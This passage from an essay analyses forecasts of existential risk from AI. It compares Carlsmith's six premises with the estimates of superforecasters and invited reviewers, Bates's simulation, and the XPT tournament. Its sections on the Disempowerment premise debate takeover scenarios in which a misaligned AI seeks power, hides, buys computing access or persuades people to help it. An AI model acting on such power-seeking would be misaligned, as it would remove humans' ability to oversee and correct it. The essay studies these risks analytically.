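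The medians also make Disempowerment look more dominant than it was for individual forecasters. Among the AI experts, the premise on which a forecaster's answer differed from Carlsmith's by the largest ratio was Catastrophe for five, High-Impact Failures for four and Disempowerment for only one. Among the others it was Disempowerment for six, Timelines for two and Alignment Difficulty for two, and the forecaster who answered in words could go under either of the last two premises. Disempowerment has the largest share of the group's gap because 18 of the 21 forecasters gave it less than Carlsmith's 40%. One gave exactly 40%, and two gave more.

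### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy's invited reviewers answered the same questions, most of them before the superforecasters did. Besides those already mentioned, they included Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. Carlsmith identified the two anonymous reviewers only as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist also reviewed the report but did not want the review made public.

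| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
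| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | merged | merged | merged | merged | merged | over 77% |

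Soares merged the premises after Timelines into two. He gave 85% to Timelines, 95% to something like Alignment Difficulty (assuming only Timelines), and 95% to existential catastrophe following from that, for a product of about 77%.

The highest total is nearly four million times the lowest. That ratio means little, because Open Philanthropy had asked for only "a loose sense" of each reviewer's view, in the words of the instructions on Aschenbrenner's form, and nobody can estimate a probability as small as 0.00002% very precisely. Without the two highest and two lowest, the totals still run from 0.4% to 30%, a ratio of 75. The middle six run from 0.5% to 12%, a ratio of 24, which is about as large as the gap between Carlsmith's product and the panel's. Garfinkel and Soares, who both worked on AI risk professionally, are almost 200-fold apart, so the specialists differ from one another by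 more than superforecasters, as a group, differ from Carlsmith.

They also disagree about different things. Ten of the twelve gave enough figures to find the premise on which they depart furthest from Carlsmith.

| Premise of largest departure | Reviewers below Carlsmith on it | Reviewers above Carlsmith on it |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Aschenbrenner, Wallace | |
| Alignment Difficulty | Garfinkel, Thorstad | Levinstein, Nanda |
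| High-Impact Failures | Tarsney, the anonymous engineer | |
| Disempowerment | | Kokotajlo, Lifland |

Wallace put Timelines at 10% partly because he suspected that nobody will know how to build an APS system without also understanding its goals. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he doubted the comparison pessimists draw with human evolution. The anonymous engineer thought alignment was probably very hard but expected warning shots to keep the damage below a trillion dollars. The engineer also found Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.

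Thorstad's total is so low because he put Alignment Difficulty at one in a thousand. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with almost any goal will tend to seek power, and has since written about that claim at length. He also doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. *What power seeking theorems do not show* also mentions technological objections to the first premise, Timelines, and financial or political objections to Incentives, but his review put Timelines at 75%, higher than Carlsmith did.

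Each sceptic in the table therefore has one or two very low figures, in different columns from one sceptic to the next. This is why the reviewers' median total is about 2.8%, roughly half of Carlsmith's 5%, even though their median figure is lower than his on only one premise.

| Premise | Reviewers' median | Carlsmith | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
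| Alignment Difficulty | 57.5% | 40% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 40% |

These medians exclude Soares's merged answers. The reviewers and the panel are close on the first three premises and almost identical on Alignment Difficulty. They start to differ at High-Impact Failures, and the gap is again largest on Disempowerment, where the reviewers' median is 50% and the panel's is 5%. Carlsmith's own figures must have drawn some reviewers towards his estimates, since Aschenbrenner adopted three of the six unchanged. But the superforecasters had also seen those figures and moved away from them, so anchoring does not explain the difference between the groups.

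The groups disagree most about Disempowerment, though two individual specialists may disagree about any of the premises. A debate that settled what happens after a trillion-dollar failure would bring the superforecasters' median much closer to the reviewers'. It would have little effect on Wallace's total, which is low because of Timelines. Wallace already gives Disempowerment 75%, well above Carlsmith's estimate.

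### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith did not defer to the panel's 1%, mostly for reasons to do with the forecasters' essays and their record on distant questions. He compared himself to the domain experts in the XPT, who still disagreed with superforecasters after months of discussion. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning because superforecasters had now given lower estimates than his in two projects, and neither financial markets nor academic economists seemed to expect the explosive growth that advanced AI might bring.

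Carlsmith was responding to the total, and he did not discuss accepting the panel's figures for some premises and his own for others. Someone who trusts the panel on the first three premises and Carlsmith on the last three should put the risk at 10.3%, twice his original figure and about the same as his revised one. Someone who does the reverse should put it at 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which questions superforecasters are good at. Their record comes largely from geopolitics, which is little help in judging whether anyone will be able to build an APS system by 2070. It may be more help in judging how governments and armies would react to a trillion-dollar disaster, which is part of Disempowerment, the premise on which they differ most from him. A reader who gives their record any weight has most reason to do so there. But Disempowerment also depends on how capable the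 systems are, and superforecasters have no special record on that question.

Carlsmith was even less inclined to defer to the panel's 40% on Catastrophe because he considered that premise "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics rather than empirical forecasting". Skill at predicting elections doesn't qualify anyone to judge how good a future run by machines would be. But even if the panel had given Catastrophe Carlsmith's 95%, the product of its six probabilities would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

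The premise is also partly empirical, as Carlsmith's written exchange with Aschenbrenner shows. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, and one of his two reasons was a prediction about which systems would end up in charge. He expected people to fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and win, so the systems that did take over would mostly have goals that were slightly off and that nobody minded much. His example is an AI that maximises economic output, properly understood, and neglects opera. He thought humanity already does something like that, and that the likeliest result would resemble a political party you dislike coming to power. Carlsmith replied that in most cases where the first five premises hold, people would badly want to stop what was happening and be unable to. They therefore disagree about the same facts that determine whether the Disempowerment premise holds.

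Aschenbrenner's other reason is ethical. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he saw no reason why training should not do the same for an AI. He also thought a smarter system might know better than we do what is right. Carlsmith holds that the values worth pursuing depend on what humans happen to care about. He asked whether a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would develop anything like human morality, and whether Aschenbrenner would be neutral between its values and his own. As Carlsmith said, forecasters have nothing to contribute to this part, but neither his own 95% nor their 40% is a forecast.

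Misreadings may account for some of the low figures too. Carlsmith flagged the anonymous computer scientist's answer of far below 0.1% as a possible misinterpretation. The question takes permanent disempowerment as given, and an answer that low looks more like the chance that all six premises hold. Four of the ten AI-expert superforecasters gave Catastrophe 10% or less, and some of them may have made the same mistake.

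### What Disempowerment contains

Disempowerment may combine every doubt that doesn't fit another premise. If it instead marks a single disagreement, finding out who is right should close most of the gap between the groups. The premise covers a very wide range, from a loss of about 1% of a year's global output to a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith's report discusses how quickly AI abilities would grow, whether warnings would come, how AI systems might gain power, whether people would correct their mistakes, and whether humans could share power with AI. A forecaster who is moderately optimistic about each of these can record that optimism only in this premise, apart from the share that goes to High-Impact Failures.

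People can also apply the same opinion to different premises. The anonymous engineer and Aschenbrenner both believed that people would notice misbehaving systems and deal with them. The engineer therefore gave High-Impact Failures only 10%, but gave Disempowerment 90%, presumably because a failure that got past those defences would be hard to stop. Aschenbrenner thought damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible and accepted 65% for High-Impact Failures, but applied this belief about correction to Disempowerment and gave it 20%. Their separate estimates suggest a strong disagreement about both premises, but multiplying the two gives 9% for the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner.

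Some of the dispute over Disempowerment may be about Timelines. The panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but gave AGI only 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Carlsmith accepted that the two thresholds differ but wondered whether they differ enough to justify the gap between 80% and 40%. A forecaster who thinks of APS systems as fairly limited machines will readily agree that they are coming but will not expect them to take over the world. The definition allowed this reading. Thorstad and Lifland both asked for more clarity about strategic awareness. One superforecaster gave a complete set of answers for each of two readings of the term, and Carlsmith averaged them.

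This probably explains at most a twofold difference between the panel and Carlsmith. Suppose that only AGI could disempower humanity, and that half of the futures with APS systems also have AGI, as the panel's figures imply. Futures that have already had a trillion-dollar failure are probably more likely than that to contain AGI, so the panel's 5% would correspond to between 5% and 10% in the futures with AGI. Carlsmith's estimate is eight times the panel's, which leaves at least a fourfold disagreement about what such systems could do and how people would respond.

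The boundary between Disempowerment and Catastrophe is also blurred. Aschenbrenner wrote that his 20% for Disempowerment mostly counted catastrophic takeovers, and that he would have put Catastrophe lower than 50% if he had counted milder ones. But if the first figure covers only catastrophic cases, the second should be close to 100%, and his total should be about 1% instead of 0.5%. Treating the two premises as one avoids the problem. Given a trillion-dollar failure, Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe, and the panel's imply 2%. This combined step accounts for 92% of the gap between their products, regardless of how forecasters divided cases between the two premises.

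Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagreed more narrowly, about whether competition would keep humans in control. Aschenbrenner thought a dangerous system would appear among other capable systems and rival powers, which would restrain it much as other countries restrain China and governments restrain Amazon. Carlsmith answered that rival AIs could restrain one another and still leave people with no say. He imagined several systems, each maximising clicks on a different website, that were too evenly matched for any to win but too powerful for any human institution to compete with.

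Aschenbrenner then proposed that people could use some AI systems against others. He thought American and Chinese military systems would combine against humans only after a very unlikely common failure. Carlsmith saw an obvious common cause for such a failure, since nobody has worked out how to build aligned systems and so everyone who builds an APS system builds a misaligned one. He added that these systems need not cooperate with each other, and that anyone who wants a misaligned system to win a fight has to give it more resources and freedom. Aschenbrenner also suggested that a navy could stop shipments of computer chips to a rogue system and that missiles could destroy its data centres. Carlsmith replied that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a finished system might do great harm with a small share of the world's chips, and that it could hide, buy access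 or persuade people to help.

Carlsmith took this to show that their main disagreement was over whether humans who cannot build aligned APS systems could stay competitive through other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, control of chips and existing armies. Aschenbrenner thought they could, and Carlsmith thought these advantages would at best give them more time. This disagreement is much more specific than the gap between 20% and 40%, and they found it by arguing in writing about each other's reasons. The panel's 5% may rest on the same belief as Aschenbrenner's, on doubts about how capable the systems will be, or on a mixture that varies between forecasters.

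As a remedy, Nanda proposed in his review that warning shots be made a separate step. Splitting Disempowerment further would show whether the gap has a single source. Suppose it were split into three parts, in which warnings fail to bring an adequate response, the systems are then able to overpower humanity, and humanity never recovers control. Carlsmith's 40% could come from 74% on each part, and the panel's 5% from 37% on each. The eightfold gap would then be three twofold gaps, and no single finding would close it. Alternatively, Carlsmith and the panel might agree on two parts and differ eightfold on the third, which would give researchers one question to work on. More steps would also add to the downward pressure on estimates that Soares complained of, so the panel would need to estimate the undivided premise as well.

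## Whether the multiplied premises match direct estimates

Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the overall probability of catastrophe directly, as well as the probability of each of the six premises. If they committed the multi-stage fallacy, their six estimates should multiply to less than their direct estimate. The product was lower than the direct estimate in May 2023 but higher in September 2022.

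| Round | Six medians multiplied | Median overall probability stated |
|---|---|---|
| 21 superforecasters alone, September 2022 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Panel, May 2023 | 0.2% | 1% |

In May, the panel's direct estimate was about five times the product of its premise estimates, as Soares would have predicted. When the first 21 panelists worked alone, their direct estimate was only a third of their product. But each product combines medians that come from different people, so it can be far from what any of them believe.

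The product of a panel's median answers can differ from its median total even when each forecaster is consistent, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose three forecasters answer two premises. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% to both. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median total is 9%. But the median answer to each premise is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%. The product can also be lower than the median total. If the three answer 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% to both, their medians multiply to 4%, while their median total is 18%.

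### The individual answers

Multiplying each person's own six answers avoids this problem. For 13 of the 21 superforecasters in September 2022, the product matches their stated total, allowing for rounding. Another wrote only "Less than 1%", which is consistent with a product of 0.01%, and one left a premise blank. The remaining six are listed below.

| Superforecaster | Own six answers multiplied | Total stated |
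|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

AI expert 10 answered for two readings of "strategic awareness", and the product of the averaged answers needn't equal the average of the two totals. Non-expert 10 also answered 20% for Catastrophe, so their 20% total is probably conditional on the earlier premises holding.

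AI experts 4 and 9 are harder to explain. Expert 4's direct estimate of 5% is 700 times the product of the six answers. The first four answers alone multiply to 2.4%, so this forecaster can't consistently have meant that all six premises had a 5% chance of holding. Expert 9's first five answers multiply to 4.1%, well below the direct estimate of 15%. The two experts gave the Catastrophe premise 6% and 10%, but misreading it can't fully explain the gaps, because even with 95% there, their products would be only 0.1% and 3.9%. They may have been counting routes to catastrophe that bypass the premises, though for expert 4 those routes would have to make up nearly all of the risk. Or they may have trusted an overall impression more than the multiplication, as Yudkowsky would advise. Expert 4 declined to publish a review that might have explained the difference.

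The questionnaire ended by asking forecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction. The 13 matching totals suggest that most forecasters saw no reason to overrule the product. But they are weak evidence that the product matched forecasters' intuitions, because many of the 13 had probably just multiplied. Two of them gave totals of 0.000009% and 0.000002%, which nobody reaches by intuition. Excluding the two people who gave double answers, three forecasters gave totals well above their products and one gave a total below. This fits the fallacy, but four people are too few to show much.

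Seventeen superforecasters gave a single number for every premise and for the total. Their figures, together with AI expert 10's averaged answers, can show how much the multiplication mattered for the group.

| 18 superforecasters, September 2022 | Own six answers multiplied | Total stated |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Mean | 1.6% | 2.6% |

The direct estimates have a higher median and mean than the multiplied premises, but by at most 60%. In both sets of figures, the mean is eight to ten times the median. Three forecasters, who gave direct estimates of 7.7%, 12% and 15%, account for nearly three-quarters of the mean direct estimate. The choice between mean and median therefore affects a summary of these superforecasters' views more than the choice between direct estimates and multiplied premises.

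The same check isn't possible for May 2023, because only medians are public for that round. If the 12 newcomers stated higher totals than the first 21 but gave lower answers to the last three premises, the fivefold gap could have appeared without any individual becoming less consistent. Discussion may also have persuaded some forecasters to stop relying on the products of their premise estimates. The May gap is therefore compatible with the multi-stage fallacy but doesn't test it.

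### The panel's answers about AGI

The panel's answers to supplementary questions allow another check. The panel estimated a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice the panel's direct estimate of 1% for Carlsmith's scenario and about twelve times the product of its premise estimates.

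Much of the difference must come from the later deadline. The panel gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070, so in 70% of the cases where AGI arrives by 2070, a catastrophe has less than 27 years to happen before Carlsmith's deadline. The XPT's superforecasters, asked to assume AGI by 2070, estimated that only a third of the extinction risk up to 2200 would come before 2100. If Good Judgment's panel spread its risk over time in the same way, 0.8 of its 2.4 percentage points would fall before 2100, and less before 2070.

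Carlsmith's premises and the AGI question each cover catastrophes that the other leaves out. His premises include catastrophes caused by APS systems that fall short of AGI, and the panel thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070. The AGI question includes losses of control that skip one of his steps, such as a takeover with no trillion-dollar failure beforehand. Allowing for both differences, the AGI answers point to a figure for 2070 between 0.2% and 1%, which doesn't favour either the multiplied or the direct estimate.

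### Simulating forecasters who disagree

Alex Bates argued that people who multiply premises usually overstate the risk. His *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, one of the winners of Open Philanthropy's contest, applies a technique that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when there ought to be many. The usual estimate of the number of civilisations multiplies several very uncertain quantities, such as the share of planets on which life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that the average number can be large even if there is a good chance that we are alone.

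Bates, whose background was in health economics, searched for models that list the steps to an AI catastrophe and give each a probability. He found only Carlsmith's, for which ten reviewers had also given probabilities. Because his essay was for the Future Fund's competition, he adapted the premises to its question, dropping Timelines and the 2070 deadline and adding a premise that nobody deliberately orders the AGI to do something catastrophic. He then surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

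Their average answers were 97% for strong incentives, 73% for alignment being much harder, 63% for nobody ordering a catastrophe, 85% for the AGI gaining the means to do a lot of damage, 57% for its power growing until it disempowers nearly everyone, and 87% for this being an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%. The 14 experts' answers multiply to 29.6%, while their direct estimate was 39.1%. Bates thought the two methods roughly agreed, but the direct estimate is higher in both groups, as critics of multiplication would expect.

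Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, each the product of six answers, one per premise, taken from randomly chosen respondents. About half were below 3%, the level at which the Future Fund would have paid $1.5 million, and about 5% were at 50% or more. He took the geometric mean of the odds, the method Samotsvety used after trimming its extreme forecasts, and got 1.6%. He concluded that the risk is probably low, and that a funder should spend more on finding out whether it is.

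The low results occur because a single low answer pulls an artificial forecast down, and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

### Why the average changes the answer

This asymmetry doesn't lower the ordinary mean. If the premises are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means:

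E(X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆) = E(X₁) × E(X₂) × … × E(X₆)

Suppose two premises each have an equal chance of being 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and their mean is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. The geometric mean of the four products' odds gives only about 12.5%, because a fall from 9% to 1% is nearly as large in log odds as a rise from 9% to 50%.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that Bates could have found the simulation's ordinary mean without running it. Bates multiplied the ordinary means of his respondents' answers and got 9.74%, and the mean of his 5,000 artificial forecasts was 9.65%. He also answered a question about what happens when each respondent's six answers stay together.

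| How the survey answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average each premise, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then average | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The estimated risk therefore fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because of where Bates applied the geometric mean of odds. Using it on each premise gives a high average when some people are almost certain the premise is true. For example, answers of 99.9% and 50% have an ordinary mean of 75% but a geometric mean of about 97%. Using it on the products instead gives a low average when some people are almost certain that catastrophe won't happen. If he had used ordinary means throughout, the risk would have been 9.7% both before and after the simulation.

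The right average depends on its purpose. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in judging the prize, argued for the ordinary mean with a bet. You win only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and you should act on the average, 25%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, you gain $5 on average by accepting. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would put the chance at about 9% and refuse.

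By the same argument, Bates's results rule out 1.6% as an overall probability. About 5% of the artificial forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. Someone who thought each forecast equally likely to be right would have to put the overall risk at 2.5% or more, even if all the other forecasts were zero.

The comparison with aliens fails for the same reason. In Scott Alexander's version, God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none except ours if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but it is no surprise to see none. That average is a number of civilisations, not the probability that there are none. In the case of AI, the quantities being averaged are already probabilities of the event, so their average is the overall probability. If the coin decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

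Geometric means are easier to justify when several people estimate the same thing. Commenters cited two large evaluations in which the geometric mean of odds predicted real events better than the ordinary mean of probabilities. But while Samotsvety averaged its members' overall probabilities, most of the artificial forecasts Bates averaged were not the opinion of anyone in his survey.

### Mixing the answers of people who disagree

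Other critics objected to the mixing itself. One imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six premises 10%, which multiply to one in a million, while Bjorn gives each 99%, which multiply to 94%. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47%. If a computer picks each premise's answer from Aida or Bjorn at random, the mean of the results is only 2.6%, because the computer rarely picks Bjorn for all six. The mixing treats the two as if each might be right about some of the premises, when they probably disagree about all six for the same reason.

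Disagreement between people also differs from one person's uncertainty. One forecaster might give 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might give 50% because he thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. A funder could learn a lot by investigating how hard alignment is and nothing by investigating the coin toss, but the simulation treats the two forecasts identically. The share of artificial forecasts below 3% therefore doesn't measure how likely we are to live in a low-risk world.

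Bates had already described his method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and called this the strongest argument against it. But he knew of no strong theoretical reason to expect any two premises to be closely linked. In the survey, he found more correlation between premises than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment. To estimate the effect, he compared the last two rows of the table. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%, which he thought too small a change to matter when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

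That reply works only for the geometric mean. With the ordinary mean, keeping each person's answers together raises the risk from 9.7% to 17.3%, slightly above Beckstead's 15%. The essay's low figure therefore depends on both of its contested choices, and if both are reversed, the Future Fund has no reason, based on the survey, to lower its estimate. A few extreme answers also affect the result. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise, in response to a commenter's question, his geometric mean rose to about 7%.

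The survey does contain some evidence for the multi-stage fallacy, but Bates's comparison hid it. He compared the average direct estimate, 23.2%, with 18.7%, the product of the average answers to each premise. The like-for-like comparison is with the 2.3% he got by multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the products in the same way as the direct estimates. Apart from some missing data, the two figures should be equal if every respondent was consistent, yet the direct estimate is ten times as high. A handful of people could account for much of the gap. Ten of the 42 gave at least one answer below 10%, and one gave four. Four such answers multiply to less than 0.01%, so if that person directly estimated even 1%, their two estimates would differ by a factor of more than a hundred. As with AI expert 4, it is hard to say whether such people misjudged the steps, misjudged the whole,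 or had other routes to catastrophe in mind.

Bates cared more about the spread of opinion than about any average, and these objections don't undermine one of his findings. The 14 self-described experts differed greatly from the full group only on whether an AGI's power would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone, averaging 76% against the full group's 57%. This question is close to Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, the one on which Good Judgment's panel differs most from him. Bates suggested that researchers who want to persuade people of the danger should explain why a misbehaving AI would be hard to contain, since his respondents already largely agreed that alignment would be difficult.

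### What experiments say about splitting a question

The way a question divides up an event changes the probability people give it. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events, so the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how much detail the description includes. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

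According to support theory, listing the ways something can happen makes it seem more likely. Carlsmith's premises are steps that must all happen, so a forecaster who goes through them considers six points at which catastrophe might be avoided and may find survival more likely. A list of different routes to an AI takeover would presumably have the opposite effect. Support theory is a reason to expect Carlsmith's format to lower estimates, but it does not show whether the higher or lower estimate is closer to the truth.

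Experiments on accuracy are more favourable to splitting questions. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon asked one group of people to estimate unfamiliar quantities directly and another to estimate them through component questions. The second group did better, especially on subjects they knew little about. AI takeover is also an unfamiliar subject, but the benefit may not carry over. Splitting works well for quantities because an overestimate of one component can offset an underestimate of another. If forecasters are reluctant to go near 100% on any premise, they will underestimate the likely premises, and multiplying will compound those errors.

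The forecasting competition that produced the first superforecasters offers little help. Tetlock advises forecasters to break hard problems into manageable parts. But when his team asked trained forecasters which principles from their training they had used, only comparing an event with similar past events was associated with significantly greater accuracy, according to AI Impacts. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so the competition didn't test forecasters on risks as small as the ones at issue here. Rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest five percentage points made them less accurate, though AI Impacts notes that the correct figure may be ten. Either way, this is evidence of precision to within several percentage points, and the panel's multiplied and direct estimates in May were less than one point apart.

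For tiny risks, the scale on which people answer can matter more than whether they multiply. When FRI changed the format and examples in its surveys of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but a person who thinks in whole percentages can write 1% for a risk they would call one in a thousand if asked for odds. This could explain some of the panel's fivefold gap, since multiplying premises readily produces a number like 0.2%, which people rarely give when asked directly.

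Good Judgment could separate these effects by randomly dividing a new group of superforecasters into four. Two groups would state an overall probability before seeing the premises, and two would answer the premises first. Within each pair, one group would answer in percentages and the other in odds. If the groups that saw the premises first gave much lower overall probabilities, that would be direct evidence of the multi-stage fallacy, which is currently lacking.

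## The persuasion tournament and the questions that have since resolved

Good Judgment gave its forecasters Carlsmith's premises, while FRI asked XPT participants for the probability of each outcome in a single step. FRI then gave them four months to persuade one another and paid those who did it well. The two groups barely moved closer together on AI, which suggests that argument and money were not enough to settle the dispute.

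### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

In a later post, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, the reverse of its first figures. The later count is probably correct, because 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, which would be nearly all of them if there were only 80. This doesn't affect the medians, because FRI calculated them separately for each group.

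The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons, biology and AI. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements. Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered the AI questions in the later survey, so the expert medians on AI come from few people. Peter McCluskey, the worried superforecaster who blamed the format for the lack of agreement, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met, though he met only a fraction of them.

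Over the tournament's four stages, participants recorded their forecasts and reasons, then revised both while working in teams. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen people, most of them known only by anonymous usernames. FRI offered rewards for persuasive explanations and for accurate forecasts of events up to 2030. Neither reward works for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody would be left to pay or collect if it happened, and a forecaster who correctly predicted survival would have to wait most of a century.

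For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Suppose someone puts extinction from AI at 10% but expects a median of 0.5% from the superforecasters and 4% from the experts. As soon as the tournament ends, FRI can compare the last two numbers with the actual medians, 0.38% and 3%, but it can't check the 10%. The method rewards people for understanding how others think, in the hope that those who do this well also forecast well. Some evidence supports this for short-range questions, but nobody knows if it holds over decades.

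Participants who scored well on this measure gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts also gave lower estimates than other experts. This may be weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because superforecasters outscored experts only by predicting other superforecasters better. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their advantage may only reflect how well they know their colleagues.

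### Where the groups finished

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes of death combined. The table lists them beside the medians for AI and nuclear war.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
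| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

FRI described the groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. As ratios, though, the gaps between their extinction estimates for AI and for nuclear war are nearly the same size. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, suggested in his interview with 80,000 Hours that this might reflect a more general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is.

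Someone who thinks civilisation breaks easily will give higher figures for both the High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment premises, whatever they believe about AI. An argument about AI would then change those figures less than an argument about how well societies recover from disasters, which would make it harder to settle the matter premise by premise.

The XPT didn't break the risk into premises, but the table still helps show where superforecasters and experts disagree about AI. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe, once it has killed a tenth of humanity, goes on to kill nearly everyone. That chance is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Medians from different questions don't divide exactly, but the two groups seem close on this point. Most of their eightfold gap on extinction comes from the 5.6-fold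 difference over whether AI kills a tenth of humanity. Participants often gave the difficulty of hunting down the last few thousand survivors as a reason for low estimates, but this can explain only a small part of the gap.

Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war and 38 times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. They ranked nuclear war above AI only as a potential cause of the death of a tenth of humanity, giving it a 4% chance. Their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03%, so they placed more than nine-tenths of the risk up to 2100 in the second half of the century.

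The groups agreed much more on spending than on probabilities. FRI asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put AI second, behind nuclear war. Someone who thinks the danger is small can still think too few people are working on it, so a funder deciding on the next grant might get similar advice from either group.

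### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side "materially moved" the other. They thought this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence impartially, since people who share their evidence and trust one another's reasoning should end up closer together. They argued that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they did not risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they noted that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

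The overestimates are good evidence that the worried participants misjudged other people. The contrast between their short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects AI to remain manageable until it passes some threshold in the 2040s will also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. An explanation based on bias also has to cover the superforecasters, who changed their views no more than the experts did, and this evidence concerns only the worried side.

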